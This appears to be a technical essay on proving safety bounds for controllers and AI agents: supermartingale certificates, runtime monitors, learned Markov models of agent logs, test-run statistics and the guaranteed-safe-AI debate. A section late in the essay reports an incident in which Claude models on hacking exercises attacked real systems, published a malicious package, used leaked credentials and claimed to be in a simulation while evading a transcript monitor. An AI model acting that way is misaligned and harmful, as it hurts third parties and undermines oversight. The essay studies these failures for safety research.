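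Suppose a network steers a robot back to its dock. The robot starts 3 metres away, and at each step its distance x changes by a random amount, uniform between −2 and +1 metres. The run ends when x is 0 or less, and the robot is lost if x is 10 or more. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step distribution in its running example.

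The function (x + 2)/12 is never negative when x is above −2, reaches 1 at x = 10 and falls by 0.5/12 per step on average. This proves that the robot gets lost with probability at most 5/12, or 42 percent. The function e^(1.5(x − 10)) also reaches 1 at x = 10. Each step multiplies it by a random factor that averages 0.985, so it also meets the conditions, and it proves a bound of 0.003 percent. Both bounds are correct, so a poor bound may reflect a poor choice of function rather than a dangerous controller.

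No function helps if failure is certain. The robot would eventually get lost if it had to operate forever and, from every position, a run of bad luck had at least some fixed probability of pushing it out of range. Many methods therefore certify reach-avoid properties, which require the system to reach a target before it reaches a bad state.

### Training the function and checking it

Finding V by hand is rarely possible for a network controller. In *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) survey methods that train a second network to compute V. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) describes a loop between a learner and a verifier to prove that a system settles in a given region. The learner adjusts the controller and the certificate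 until the conditions seem to hold at a set of sample states. The verifier then checks the conditions on the whole state space. If it finds states that violate them, it adds those states to the training data and the learner starts again. The loop ends when the verifier proves the conditions or time runs out. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (2023) presented the first such method for reach-avoid properties that must hold with a given probability over infinite time.

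The verifier can evaluate V at only finitely many points, so it needs a limit on how fast the functions can change between them, known as a Lipschitz constant. For the robot's first certificate, (x + 2)/12, the expected decrease V(x) − E[V(x′)] is 0.0417 at every grid point. V changes by at most 1/12 per metre, and moving the robot by one metre moves its next position by one metre, so the expected decrease changes by at most 2/12 per metre. It therefore stays positive within 0.25 metres of each grid point, and 20 grid cells cover the range from 0 to 10.

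The sharper certificate is far harder to check this way. Near the dock, its value is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and its expected decrease is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, while near 10 metres it changes by as much as 1.5 per metre. With one Lipschitz constant for the whole range and cells of equal size, the verifier would need about three billion cells. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) trains a network to compute the logarithm of the certificate. For the robot, this logarithm is 1.5(x − 10), which has the same slope everywhere. The paper's verifier also refines the grid only where a condition fails, and returns to training if a finer grid clearly could not remove the violation.

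(The expected value of a network over random noise has no convenient formula either. A verifier can divide the range of the noise into cells too and use the network's highest possible value in each.)

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 cells per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells, four need 100 million and ten need 10²⁰. Solvers that check formulas over the real numbers don't need a grid, but they also slow down as the dimension grows, and according to *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), some of them report violations that don't exist.

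Published examples with complete proofs tend to be small. *Training with Hard Constraints* notes that a 2025 method for continuous-time systems by Neustroev and colleagues had only two-dimensional examples. In August 2026, *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* still listed methods for higher-dimensional nonlinear systems as future work.

Some researchers check the conditions at random sample points instead. This scales better, but it guarantees, with high confidence, only that the conditions hold outside a small region whose volume shrinks as the sample grows. The proof of the bound requires the conditions to hold everywhere the process can go, so even a tiny region of violations can invalidate the guarantee if the controller steers the process into it.

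### Value functions as certificates

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a function that estimates the policy's value at each state. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a suitable reward, the exact value function is itself a certificate.

The simplest case is a rule that the system must keep returning to a target. The reward is 1 for every step in the target, and the certificate is the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), minus the current state's value. If γ = 0.9 and a robot stays in its dock once it arrives, its value one step away is 9, so the certificate is 10 − 9 = 1. The certificate is 1.9 two steps away and 2.71 three steps away. It falls as the robot approaches because each step closer removes one discount factor from all future rewards. If the expected time to the target is at most H steps from everywhere,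 the certificate falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step on average. A function that is never negative cannot keep falling by this much indefinitely, so the robot must arrive.

Other rules about the order of events reduce to statements of the form "if A keeps happening, B keeps happening too". For these, the first theorem also requires a reward in states after which neither A nor B will ever occur again, so the designer must know which states those are. Under the second theorem, the designer doesn't need to know them and instead rewards B, penalizes A, and discounts only at steps with a reward or penalty. The reward must outweigh the penalties, so with γ = 0.99 and A expected to occur at most seven times before B, it must be at least 8.4 times the penalty.

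The theorems cover continuous spaces, but Abate and colleagues tested them only on a finite model, a 20-by-20 grid on which a robot slips sideways one time in three. For each of eight rules, they took one policy that obeys the rule with certainty and one that doesn't, and computed the values exactly from the linear equations of the finite chain. All eight policies that obey their rule with certainty gave valid certificates, and the other eight failed the check. The model checker PRISM confirmed these results and put the failing policies' probabilities of obeying their rules between 2 and 83 percent.

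A trained value network is only approximately right, and Abate and colleagues leave that case to future work. For discounted costs, the correction from the finite case still works. If V violates the inequality by at most 0.001 anywhere and γ = 0.99, the bound rises by 0.1. But the verifier must still prove that no violation in the whole space exceeds 0.001, which runs into the same difficulty in high dimensions.

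### Whether a certificate always exists

A system may satisfy its requirement even if the search for a certificate fails. For the probability of ever reaching a bad state, an exact certificate always exists, because that probability, as a function of the starting state, is itself a valid certificate. For more complicated rules, until recently, a system could obey the rule and still lack a certificate of the usual kind.

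Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a casino gambler who starts with one dollar and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. If the gambler goes into debt, the casino lends money without limit but makes the coin slightly unfavourable. The gambler is certain to end up in debt for ever. Earlier real-valued certificates could not prove this because they require the expected time until the gambler first falls into debt to be finite, and with a fair coin it is infinite.

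The new method splits the claim into two parts. First, a gambler with any positive wealth is certain to fall into debt eventually. Second, the chance of getting out of debt again stays below a fixed number less than 1. With a 45 percent chance of winning each bet, a gambler who owes one dollar gets out with probability 0.45/0.55, or 82 percent. So each fall into debt carries at least an 18 percent chance of never recovering, and the recoveries must eventually stop.

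Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues prove that every rule about the order of events splits up in a similar way. If the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a certificate exists whenever the rule holds with certainty. If the rule holds with a lower probability, certificates can prove that probability to within any chosen error. The split also works for continuous spaces, but they have no complete certificate for its first part, certain arrival. The paper contains no experiments, and finding these certificates automatically is an open problem. Henzinger and colleagues had already automated a different certificate for rules that hold with probability below 1, though only for systems described by polynomials, and tested it on random walks.

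### Unknown parameters

All these certificates assume a known model. A single certificate can also cover a range of models, just as one vector covered every break probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Mallik and Žikelić (2026) treat each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*. They prove that this preserves all probabilities, so existing certificates still apply, and they derive the conditions for avoiding bad states and for reaching a target.

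Their tool looks for polynomial certificates rather than neural ones. It divides the parameter range into boxes, tries to prove either success or failure for each, and splits the boxes it cannot decide. They tested it on three variants of a random walk on a continuous line, where the goal was to get from around 2 to at least 90 with probability 0.9. With the better of two solvers for each variant, the tool settled at least 80 percent of the range in about two minutes or less. For one variant, it could not settle 87.5 percent within the 15-minute limit with either solver.

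A proof that some strategy succeeds for every parameter value may rely on a controller that knows those values, because the certified strategy may depend on them. A fixed network usually doesn't know them. To certify such a network, a designer must either put its actions into the model first or use the stricter conditions, which cover every strategy.

### Watching the certificate during operation

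If the real environment differs from the model, the certificate may not decrease in expectation. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues test for this while the system runs in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). Even a valid certificate can rise by chance in a single step, so their monitor accumulates evidence over time by placing imaginary bets that the certificate will rise more than it should.

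In their example, a robot moves forward 0.01 or slips back 0.01, and in the model it slips one time in four. The certificate is the distance to the target. The monitor scores each slip as 3/4 and each forward step as −1/4, so the average score is zero if the model is right. If the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and always stakes half its wealth, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. Under the model, these factors average exactly 1. If a slope raises the slip probability to one half, the wealth typically grows by almost 10 percent per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps, which triggers an alarm.

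The limit of 20 follows from the same argument as the failure bound. Wealth divided by 20 is never negative, doesn't rise on average if the certificate is valid, and is at least 1 when the alarm sounds. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, however long the monitor runs. This is the paper's main theorem, and it holds for any betting strategy that never stakes more than the current wealth and doesn't depend on future observations.

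The monitor can still miss violations. Giacobbe and colleagues ran each setting in this table 50 times. The first monitor treats all past scores alike, and the second gives more weight to scores from nearby states.

| Change after deployment | Alarms, all scores alike | Alarms, nearby states favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 | 50 |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 0 | 50 |
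| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 34 |
| Linear controller 5% too weak | 19 | 16 |
| Linear controller 20% too weak | 50 | 50 |

They also monitored 16 trained pairs of controller and certificate under changed conditions. The monitor that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43 percent of runs, and the simpler one in 11 percent. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds. An alarm doesn't prove that the failure probability is above its limit either, because a function can fail the conditions even if the bound it gives is true.

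### When the controller has a memory

The monitor computes the certificate from the system's state, so an operator who hears only an alarm could not run the monitor. A recurrent network has a similar problem when it chooses actions, because it cannot observe the system's state s and acts on its memory h instead. As in the product chain, only the pair (s, h) forms a Markov process. The certificate must therefore be a function of both, V(s, h), and the inequality must hold for every pair that can occur.

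A small case can be done by hand. Take the machine whose alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if it is broken and 0.1 if it works. The network has a single memory number h, which starts at 0. Silence changes it to h/2 and an alarm to (h + 1)/2, and the network orders a repair with probability h. After one alarm it repairs at least half the time, and after two in a row at least three quarters of the time. The memory can take infinitely many values. Try

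V(working, h) = 0.95 − 0.15h and V(broken, h) = 2.8 − 2h.

Because V is a straight line in h, its expected value depends only on the average next memory, which is h/2 + 0.05 if the machine now works and h/2 + 0.4 if it is now broken. For a broken machine, the condition V ≥ c + γE[V] then becomes

2.8 − 2h ≥ (1 − h)(1 + 0.9(2 − h)) + 0.9h(0.9425 − 0.075h).

The right side is a curve that bends upwards, so if the inequality holds at h = 0 and h = 1, it holds everywhere in between. The same is true for a working machine, and four comparisons complete the proof:

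| Machine | Memory | V | c + γE[V] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 0.95 | 0.943 |
| Working | 1 | 0.80 | 0.781 |
| Broken | 0 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Broken | 1 | 0.80 | 0.781 |

The network's expected discounted cost from the start is at most 0.95, so it would satisfy a limit of 1. This bound applies to the network itself and was obtained without substituting a finite controller or sampling runs. It doesn't show whether the network meets the earlier limit of 0.2, though a network that ignores up to half of all first alarms probably exceeds that limit.

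Grids become too large when the network has more memory. The networks that Hudák and colleagues trained have 32 memory units. Dividing each unit's range into 100 intervals would give a grid of 10⁶⁴ cells, before including the environment's state. A memory that provably forgets might help, because its update shrinks differences between memory states and so keeps the Lipschitz constant low, but it would not reduce the number of dimensions.

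In theory, nothing rules out such certificates. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues' results apply to Markov chains in general, including chains over state and memory. But the controllers in Abate and colleagues' grid experiment and in Mallik and Žikelić's paper choose actions from the current state alone. Henzinger and colleagues also define their controllers without memory. They note that the method extends to finite memory, but the memory they use only tracks progress on the rule. *Lyapunov-stable neural control for state and output feedback* (2024) covers neural controllers that receive measurements instead of the full state, a setup control engineers call output feedback. Lyapunov functions prove that a system settles down, but that alone does not limit expected cost or the probability of failure.

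Under partial observation, the verifier also needs the probability of each observation in every state, because the next memory depends on the next observation and the expected value in the inequality must average over observations too. For the alarm, this takes one number for a working machine and one for a broken machine, but nobody has these probabilities for camera images or pages of text.

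## Guarantees from test runs, and the case of language-model agents

Language-model agents work with such pages of text, so nobody can supply the observation probabilities that a certificate needs. Their memory is easier to handle, at least in principle. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text in its context window, which holds at most a fixed number of tokens. Vocabulary and window are both finite, so the model is a finite-state controller whose nodes are the possible contents of the window. Its action rule draws the next token. Its update rule appends that token and any text from a user or a tool, and drops the oldest tokens once the window is full.

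### Counting the nodes of a language model

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model that reads only its own output is a Markov chain. With T tokens in the vocabulary and a window of K tokens, the chain has T + T² + … + Tᴷ states, each with only T possible successors. Zekri and colleagues computed the whole transition matrix for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens, which is short by current standards, has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ states. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, the matrix has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries.

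Zekri and colleagues also prove that the chain has exactly one long-run distribution, whatever the prompt. The model gives every token a positive probability, so it can get from any full window to any other. A model that wrote forever would therefore eventually produce every text that fits in its window, including the harmful ones, and a rule that it must never write a certain text would fail with probability 1. (Many products discard the least likely tokens before drawing one, which rules out some texts.) A useful safety rule has to cap the probability of failure within a run of limited length.

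The proven convergence rate is of no practical use at this size. It depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. If there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ windows, that probability is at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, so halving the bound would take more than 10⁵⁰⁰² tokens.

*Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that most of the counted windows are gibberish. If only b words can sensibly follow any given word, the number of sensible full windows is closer to T × bᴷ⁻¹. In the example, this gives 10¹⁰⁰⁴ windows for b = 10 and still about 10³⁰⁶ for b = 2. The smaller count is also a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because an attacker can put gibberish into the window.

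The environment is a bigger obstacle than the number of nodes. A few probabilities described the machine with the unreliable alarm, but an agent that books travel or repairs software deals with people, websites and other programs, for which there is no agreed model. *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software* (2025) treats outside inputs, such as user requests and tool results, as the choices in a decision process. Fixing a rule for these choices turns the process into a Markov chain in which every set of runs has a definite probability, but someone still has to supply the rule. Assuming the worst possible input instead, as in the earlier worst-case evaluations, would give a valid bound on the probability of misbehavior. That bound would probably be close to 1, since some text of 1,000 tokens is likely to make almost any model misbehave.

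Files and tools further increase the number of nodes. An agent that keeps notes in a one-megabyte file has eight million extra bits of memory, which multiplies the number of nodes by a factor with about 2.4 million digits. The number of nodes stays finite as long as the file has a maximum size. If the file can grow without limit, general questions about the agent become undecidable, as they do for networks with unlimited precision. If other people or programs can edit the file, it belongs to the environment, so the model of the environment must also predict their edits.

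Retraining breaks the assumption of a frozen controller because new weights mean a new action rule, so in practice a certificate for a model is valid only until the model is next retrained. One could count the weights as part of the memory, but the memory-update rule would then be the whole training procedure, including how it responds to data that nobody has collected yet.

### Markov models learned from an agent's logs

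Since nobody can write down the full chain, some researchers estimate a small one from records of what the agent did. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated household robots that a language model controls, and for self-driving cars. Experts choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so n facts give at most 2ⁿ states. A program then counts how often each state follows each other state. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, so that transition gets a probability of 16.8 percent. The program can also add one to the count of every transition the experts consider possible, so that a rare one does not get probability 0.

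The model checker PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each abstract state. If this probability falls below a threshold such as 0.9, the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In the household tests, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, and the agent still completed 80 percent as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent but left more tasks unfinished. For the cars, the monitor warned before every violation in the evaluated scenarios, though at the most lenient setting the lead time ranged from 0.01 to 16 seconds.

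So the method is useful as a warning system, but PRISM verifies only the learned chain. Wang and colleagues give a theorem that relates the chain to the agent. If the runs visit each abstract state often enough, the computed probability of staying safe is within a chosen error of the true one, at a chosen confidence. Their driving experiments used 30 recorded runs per scenario, which they describe as well below what certification needs.

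The theorem requires too much data to be usable for driving. A car's abstract state rarely changes from one tenth of a second to the next, so the long-run probabilities are extremely sensitive to small errors in the estimated transitions. Wang and colleagues put this sensitivity at 10⁷ to 10⁸, and the required number of visits grows with its square. For ten abstract states, an error of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, their formula requires about 10¹⁷ visits to each state even in the most favourable case. For driving they therefore rely on a weaker guarantee, which covers only the one probability that the monitor uses.

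The theorem also assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the abstract states. If it does not, more data will not help. For example, under Wang and colleagues' rule, the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Suppose that, when it leaves with the stove on, the robot returns after one minute in 99 percent of its absences and after 100 minutes in the other 1 percent. It then breaks the rule in 1 percent of these absences.

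The average absence lasts 1.99 minutes. In a chain learned from unlimited data, the robot returns with probability 1/1.99 in every minute, so the probability of an absence of more than ten minutes is (1 − 1/1.99)¹⁰, or 0.09 percent. The true probability is about eleven times that. Wang and colleagues add an automaton that counts time for traffic rules with deadlines, but a counter would not correct this error, because the chance of returning would still come from the learned chain and would be the same in the eleventh minute as in the first. The chain would need an extra fact that separates forgetful absences from ordinary ones.

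Language-model agents are prone to this problem because their next step depends on the whole window, and two windows can match on every listed fact but differ in everything else. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests for the problem by fitting a chain with two final states, success and failure, to an agent's logs and comparing the predicted distribution of completion times with the observed one. The fitted chain passed this test for all seven agent frameworks examined. One can also use the chain to compute several common reliability scores, such as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or that all of them do.

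But passing is weak evidence about rare failures. With 200 real and 200 simulated runs, this kind of test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) rejects the chain only if the two cumulative distributions differ by about 0.14 or more at some point. A flaw that affects one run in a hundred changes that difference by at most 0.01.

The monitor's warnings cause a further mismatch. The probabilities are computed from logs of unmonitored runs, in which the agent never received a warning, so they no longer apply once the monitor has issued one.

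### What a series of clean runs proves

Someone who only wants to know how often an agent fails can count failures in test runs instead of analyzing the chain. If the agent fails with probability p per run, the probability of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this drops below 5 percent at n = 2,995. After about 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence. The calculation needs no model of the environment and no access to the agent's weights.

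The testers must set the rules before the runs begin. If they plan to allow one failure, they need about 4,740 runs for the same conclusion. If they instead start over after every failure until a series of 3,000 comes out clean, the result is weak evidence, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has a 5 percent chance of passing a single series but a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

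A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high. At that rate, a product with a million runs a day could fail a thousand times a day. Showing that the rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many test runs.

Bounds on an average cost take many more runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, showing that the average is below a limit takes about

n = R² ln(1/α) / (2m²)

runs, where R is the range of possible costs, α the permitted chance of error and m the distance between the observed average and the limit. With R = 10, m = 0.0182 and α = 0.05, this gives the roughly 450,000 runs mentioned earlier for the machine. The exact calculation took four equations, which shows how much a known model is worth.

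### A safety test built into training

Developers can make such a test part of the training method, as Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2019 under the name Seldonian algorithms. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the user states the limit directly, such as a probability of causing harm of at most 5 percent, instead of tuning a penalty until the results look acceptable. The algorithm returns a solution only if the data contain enough evidence that it meets the limit.

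*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to the usual way of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. The method uses one part of the data to select a candidate model and the rest only for a safety test, which computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unsafe behaviour. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found". The test needs separate data because a model selected for looking safe on certain data will usually look safer on that data than on other data.

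Suppose that the limit is 5 percent and that 3 percent of the candidate's answers to 2,000 held-out prompts are harmful. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 2.7 percentage points, so the bound is 5.7 percent and the method returns nothing. With 5,000 prompts and the same share of harmful answers, the bound is 4.7 percent and the model passes.

The guarantee resembles the final evaluation in Poupart and colleagues' controller search, because bad training can waste effort but is unlikely to get an unsafe model past the test. It applies to average harm, as the labels define it, over prompts like those in the data. If another trained model supplies the labels, the bound is on harm as that model labels it. According to *Conformal Policy Control*, a Seldonian algorithm also cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. The safety test alone would work on any frozen model, given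 fresh data, but it cannot repair a model it rejects.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models the same training problem as a decision process with a discounted reward and a limit on discounted cost. It proves that its two algorithms approach the best admissible policy at a known rate. Its abstract describes existing approaches as validated only empirically, which overlooks the 2025 safety test. The convergence proof covers the training procedure, so a developer who stops training after a finite time still has to test the resulting model.

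### Runs that are not independent, and tests that models recognize

Every bound in the last two sections assumes independent runs of an unchanged agent, in situations like those it will meet in use. Runs can easily fail to be independent, for example when tasks are repeated. If 3,000 runs without a failure consist of 30 randomly chosen tasks, each repeated 100 times, the sample size for judging how the agent handles new tasks is only 30. At 95 percent confidence, the agent could still fail every time on up to 9.5 percent of all tasks.

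Ensuring that tests resemble deployment is harder. Let δ be the total variation distance between the distributions of situations in testing and in deployment. The failure probability in deployment can exceed that in testing by as much as δ. A developer who has established a failure rate of 0.1 percent in tests and wants to promise 0.2 percent in deployment must therefore show that δ is at most 0.001. No method is known for showing this for open-ended tasks.

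If a model can recognize tests, δ cannot be small. Suppose tests and real tasks are equally common and a model can tell them apart 80 percent of the time. Then δ is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Even if the model never failed in a test, the bound would allow a failure rate of 60 percent in use. A model that can recognize tests may not behave differently in them, but the test runs cannot rule this out.

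*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes models that mistook a real environment for a test, or at least wrote that they did. Four Claude models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected, and the models attacked real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

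Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and later regretted it. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded run and added signs that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

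Random testing would probably have missed these cases. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. That is about one run in 23,500, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had an 88 percent chance of containing none of the six. Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as a simulation, with an impossible task and mixed signals about what was real. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent of runs. A failure rate depends on the situations tested, and here the choice of situations changed it by a factor of thousands.

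The replication has the opposite weakness, because in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described something about its situation as fake. Some of these models might have behaved better in a real setting, though the incidents give reason to doubt this. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as rates for ordinary use. Still, the rates ranged from 12 to 82 percent across eight Claude models, so a test of one version is poor evidence about the next.

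Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because they never combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterward would have flagged only about 1 percent of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

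### The case for guarantees based on a model

Failures like these had been a main argument for a different approach. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing alone can never justify high confidence in a powerful system. Testers may overlook a serious flaw, an adversary may be better at finding harmful inputs, and a system might detect features that occur only in tests. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

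They also discuss a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without an intervention. One might conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but they object that other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars. The inference is weak even if other drivers don't change, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of driving its first million without a failure. Reaching 95 percent confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

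Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the repairing controller, these are the table of probabilities, the cost limit of 0.2 and the certificate vector. The world model should include every future effect that matters for the specification and, if possible, be conservative, much like the sets of environment models discussed earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their aim to progress in bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

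Max Tegmark made a similar proposal in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He described a program that turns a small network trained to add numbers into ordinary code, and a formal proof that this code adds all numbers correctly. This is also extraction, but it produces a program instead of a finite-state controller. Tegmark wants the law to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it bans untested drugs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that formal world models "remain challenging to construct".

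### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson considers that a large understatement. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), he argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has symbols for the parts of the world that matter most. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. The proof did not cover other risks, such as the landing itself or a defective transistor.

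For the threats that worry people most, the missing model would have to include human bodies and minds. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Even a perfect model would need measured starting conditions, and mapping about a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson also doubts that customers could ever confirm that a proof describes the machine in front of them or the chatbot they are connected to. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a certificate is for the wrong matrix P.

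Some of this criticism does not apply to what advocates propose. Dickson writes that they mostly hope for failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues' definition also allows an upper bound on the probability of harm. One commenter called the post a straw man for a related reason, arguing that proving a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body.

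Steve Omohundro, who wrote one of the papers that Dickson criticizes, argued more generally in the comments that verifying arbitrary software is impossible, but engineers can design particular systems to be easy to verify. This also answers Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits and cites a proof that even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. Such results concern the worst case, which a designer can avoid.

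A harder objection in the same discussion was that one can prove a program keeps its own memory intact, but it is unclear how to specify that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of normal requests. The specification would need to list every way that anything outside the program can fail. The replies were weak, and the Claude incidents illustrate the difficulty. Publishing a package is a normal use of the Python repository, and whether it does harm depends on what the package contains and who installs it.

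A much simpler specification, that no data leave the test environment, would have been enough in that case. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Isolation is a property of network software that engineers designed, so it is the kind of thing Omohundro wants to verify. Checking it requires no theory of how Claude behaves.

Omohundro now describes the goal as protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, not proving that an AI behaves well. Despite the title of his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes verified software, but he denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

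### What the programmes had delivered by late 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up and directed at the British research agency ARIA. According to Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

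The programme has since abandoned much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled a phase for training specialized AI systems because ordinary frontier models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It redirected the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann, who has taken over as director, now thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely.

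Dalrymple described the state of the work in a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Most of the funding had so far gone into theory, including a thesis of several hundred pages due in September. No world-modelling tool was available to try. A new proof database called Kolm was at a very early stage, and useful tools were expected at the end of 2027, when the programme ends. On the applied side, one team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes.

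By late 2026 the programme had not shown a general-purpose AI agent operating under a guarantee of the kind the 2024 paper describes. The best evidence that verification works on real systems came from an earlier programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Developments since 2024 have supported Omohundro's position on the supply of proofs, which AI systems now produce far more easily, and Dickson's position on the supply of models.

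In Dalrymple's own version of the idea, an untrusted model works inside a sealed environment and hands over a product with a proof that the product meets its specification. A small trusted program checks the proof, and only the product goes into service, so this version never required a proof about the AI itself. When asked about biological threats, Dalrymple suggested verifying that a factory makes only protective masks, rather than trying to prove that a genetic sequence is harmless.

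A finite-state controller would fit this pattern well. A language model could design one for the machine with the unreliable alarm, and solving the linear equations would show whether the controller meets the cost limit, no matter how the language model behaves elsewhere. But this works only for tasks that people can specify precisely. Dalrymple estimates that 5 to 12 percent of economic output comes from tasks specified tightly enough to have a single correct answer, so that an untrusted AI could hide nothing in the answer.
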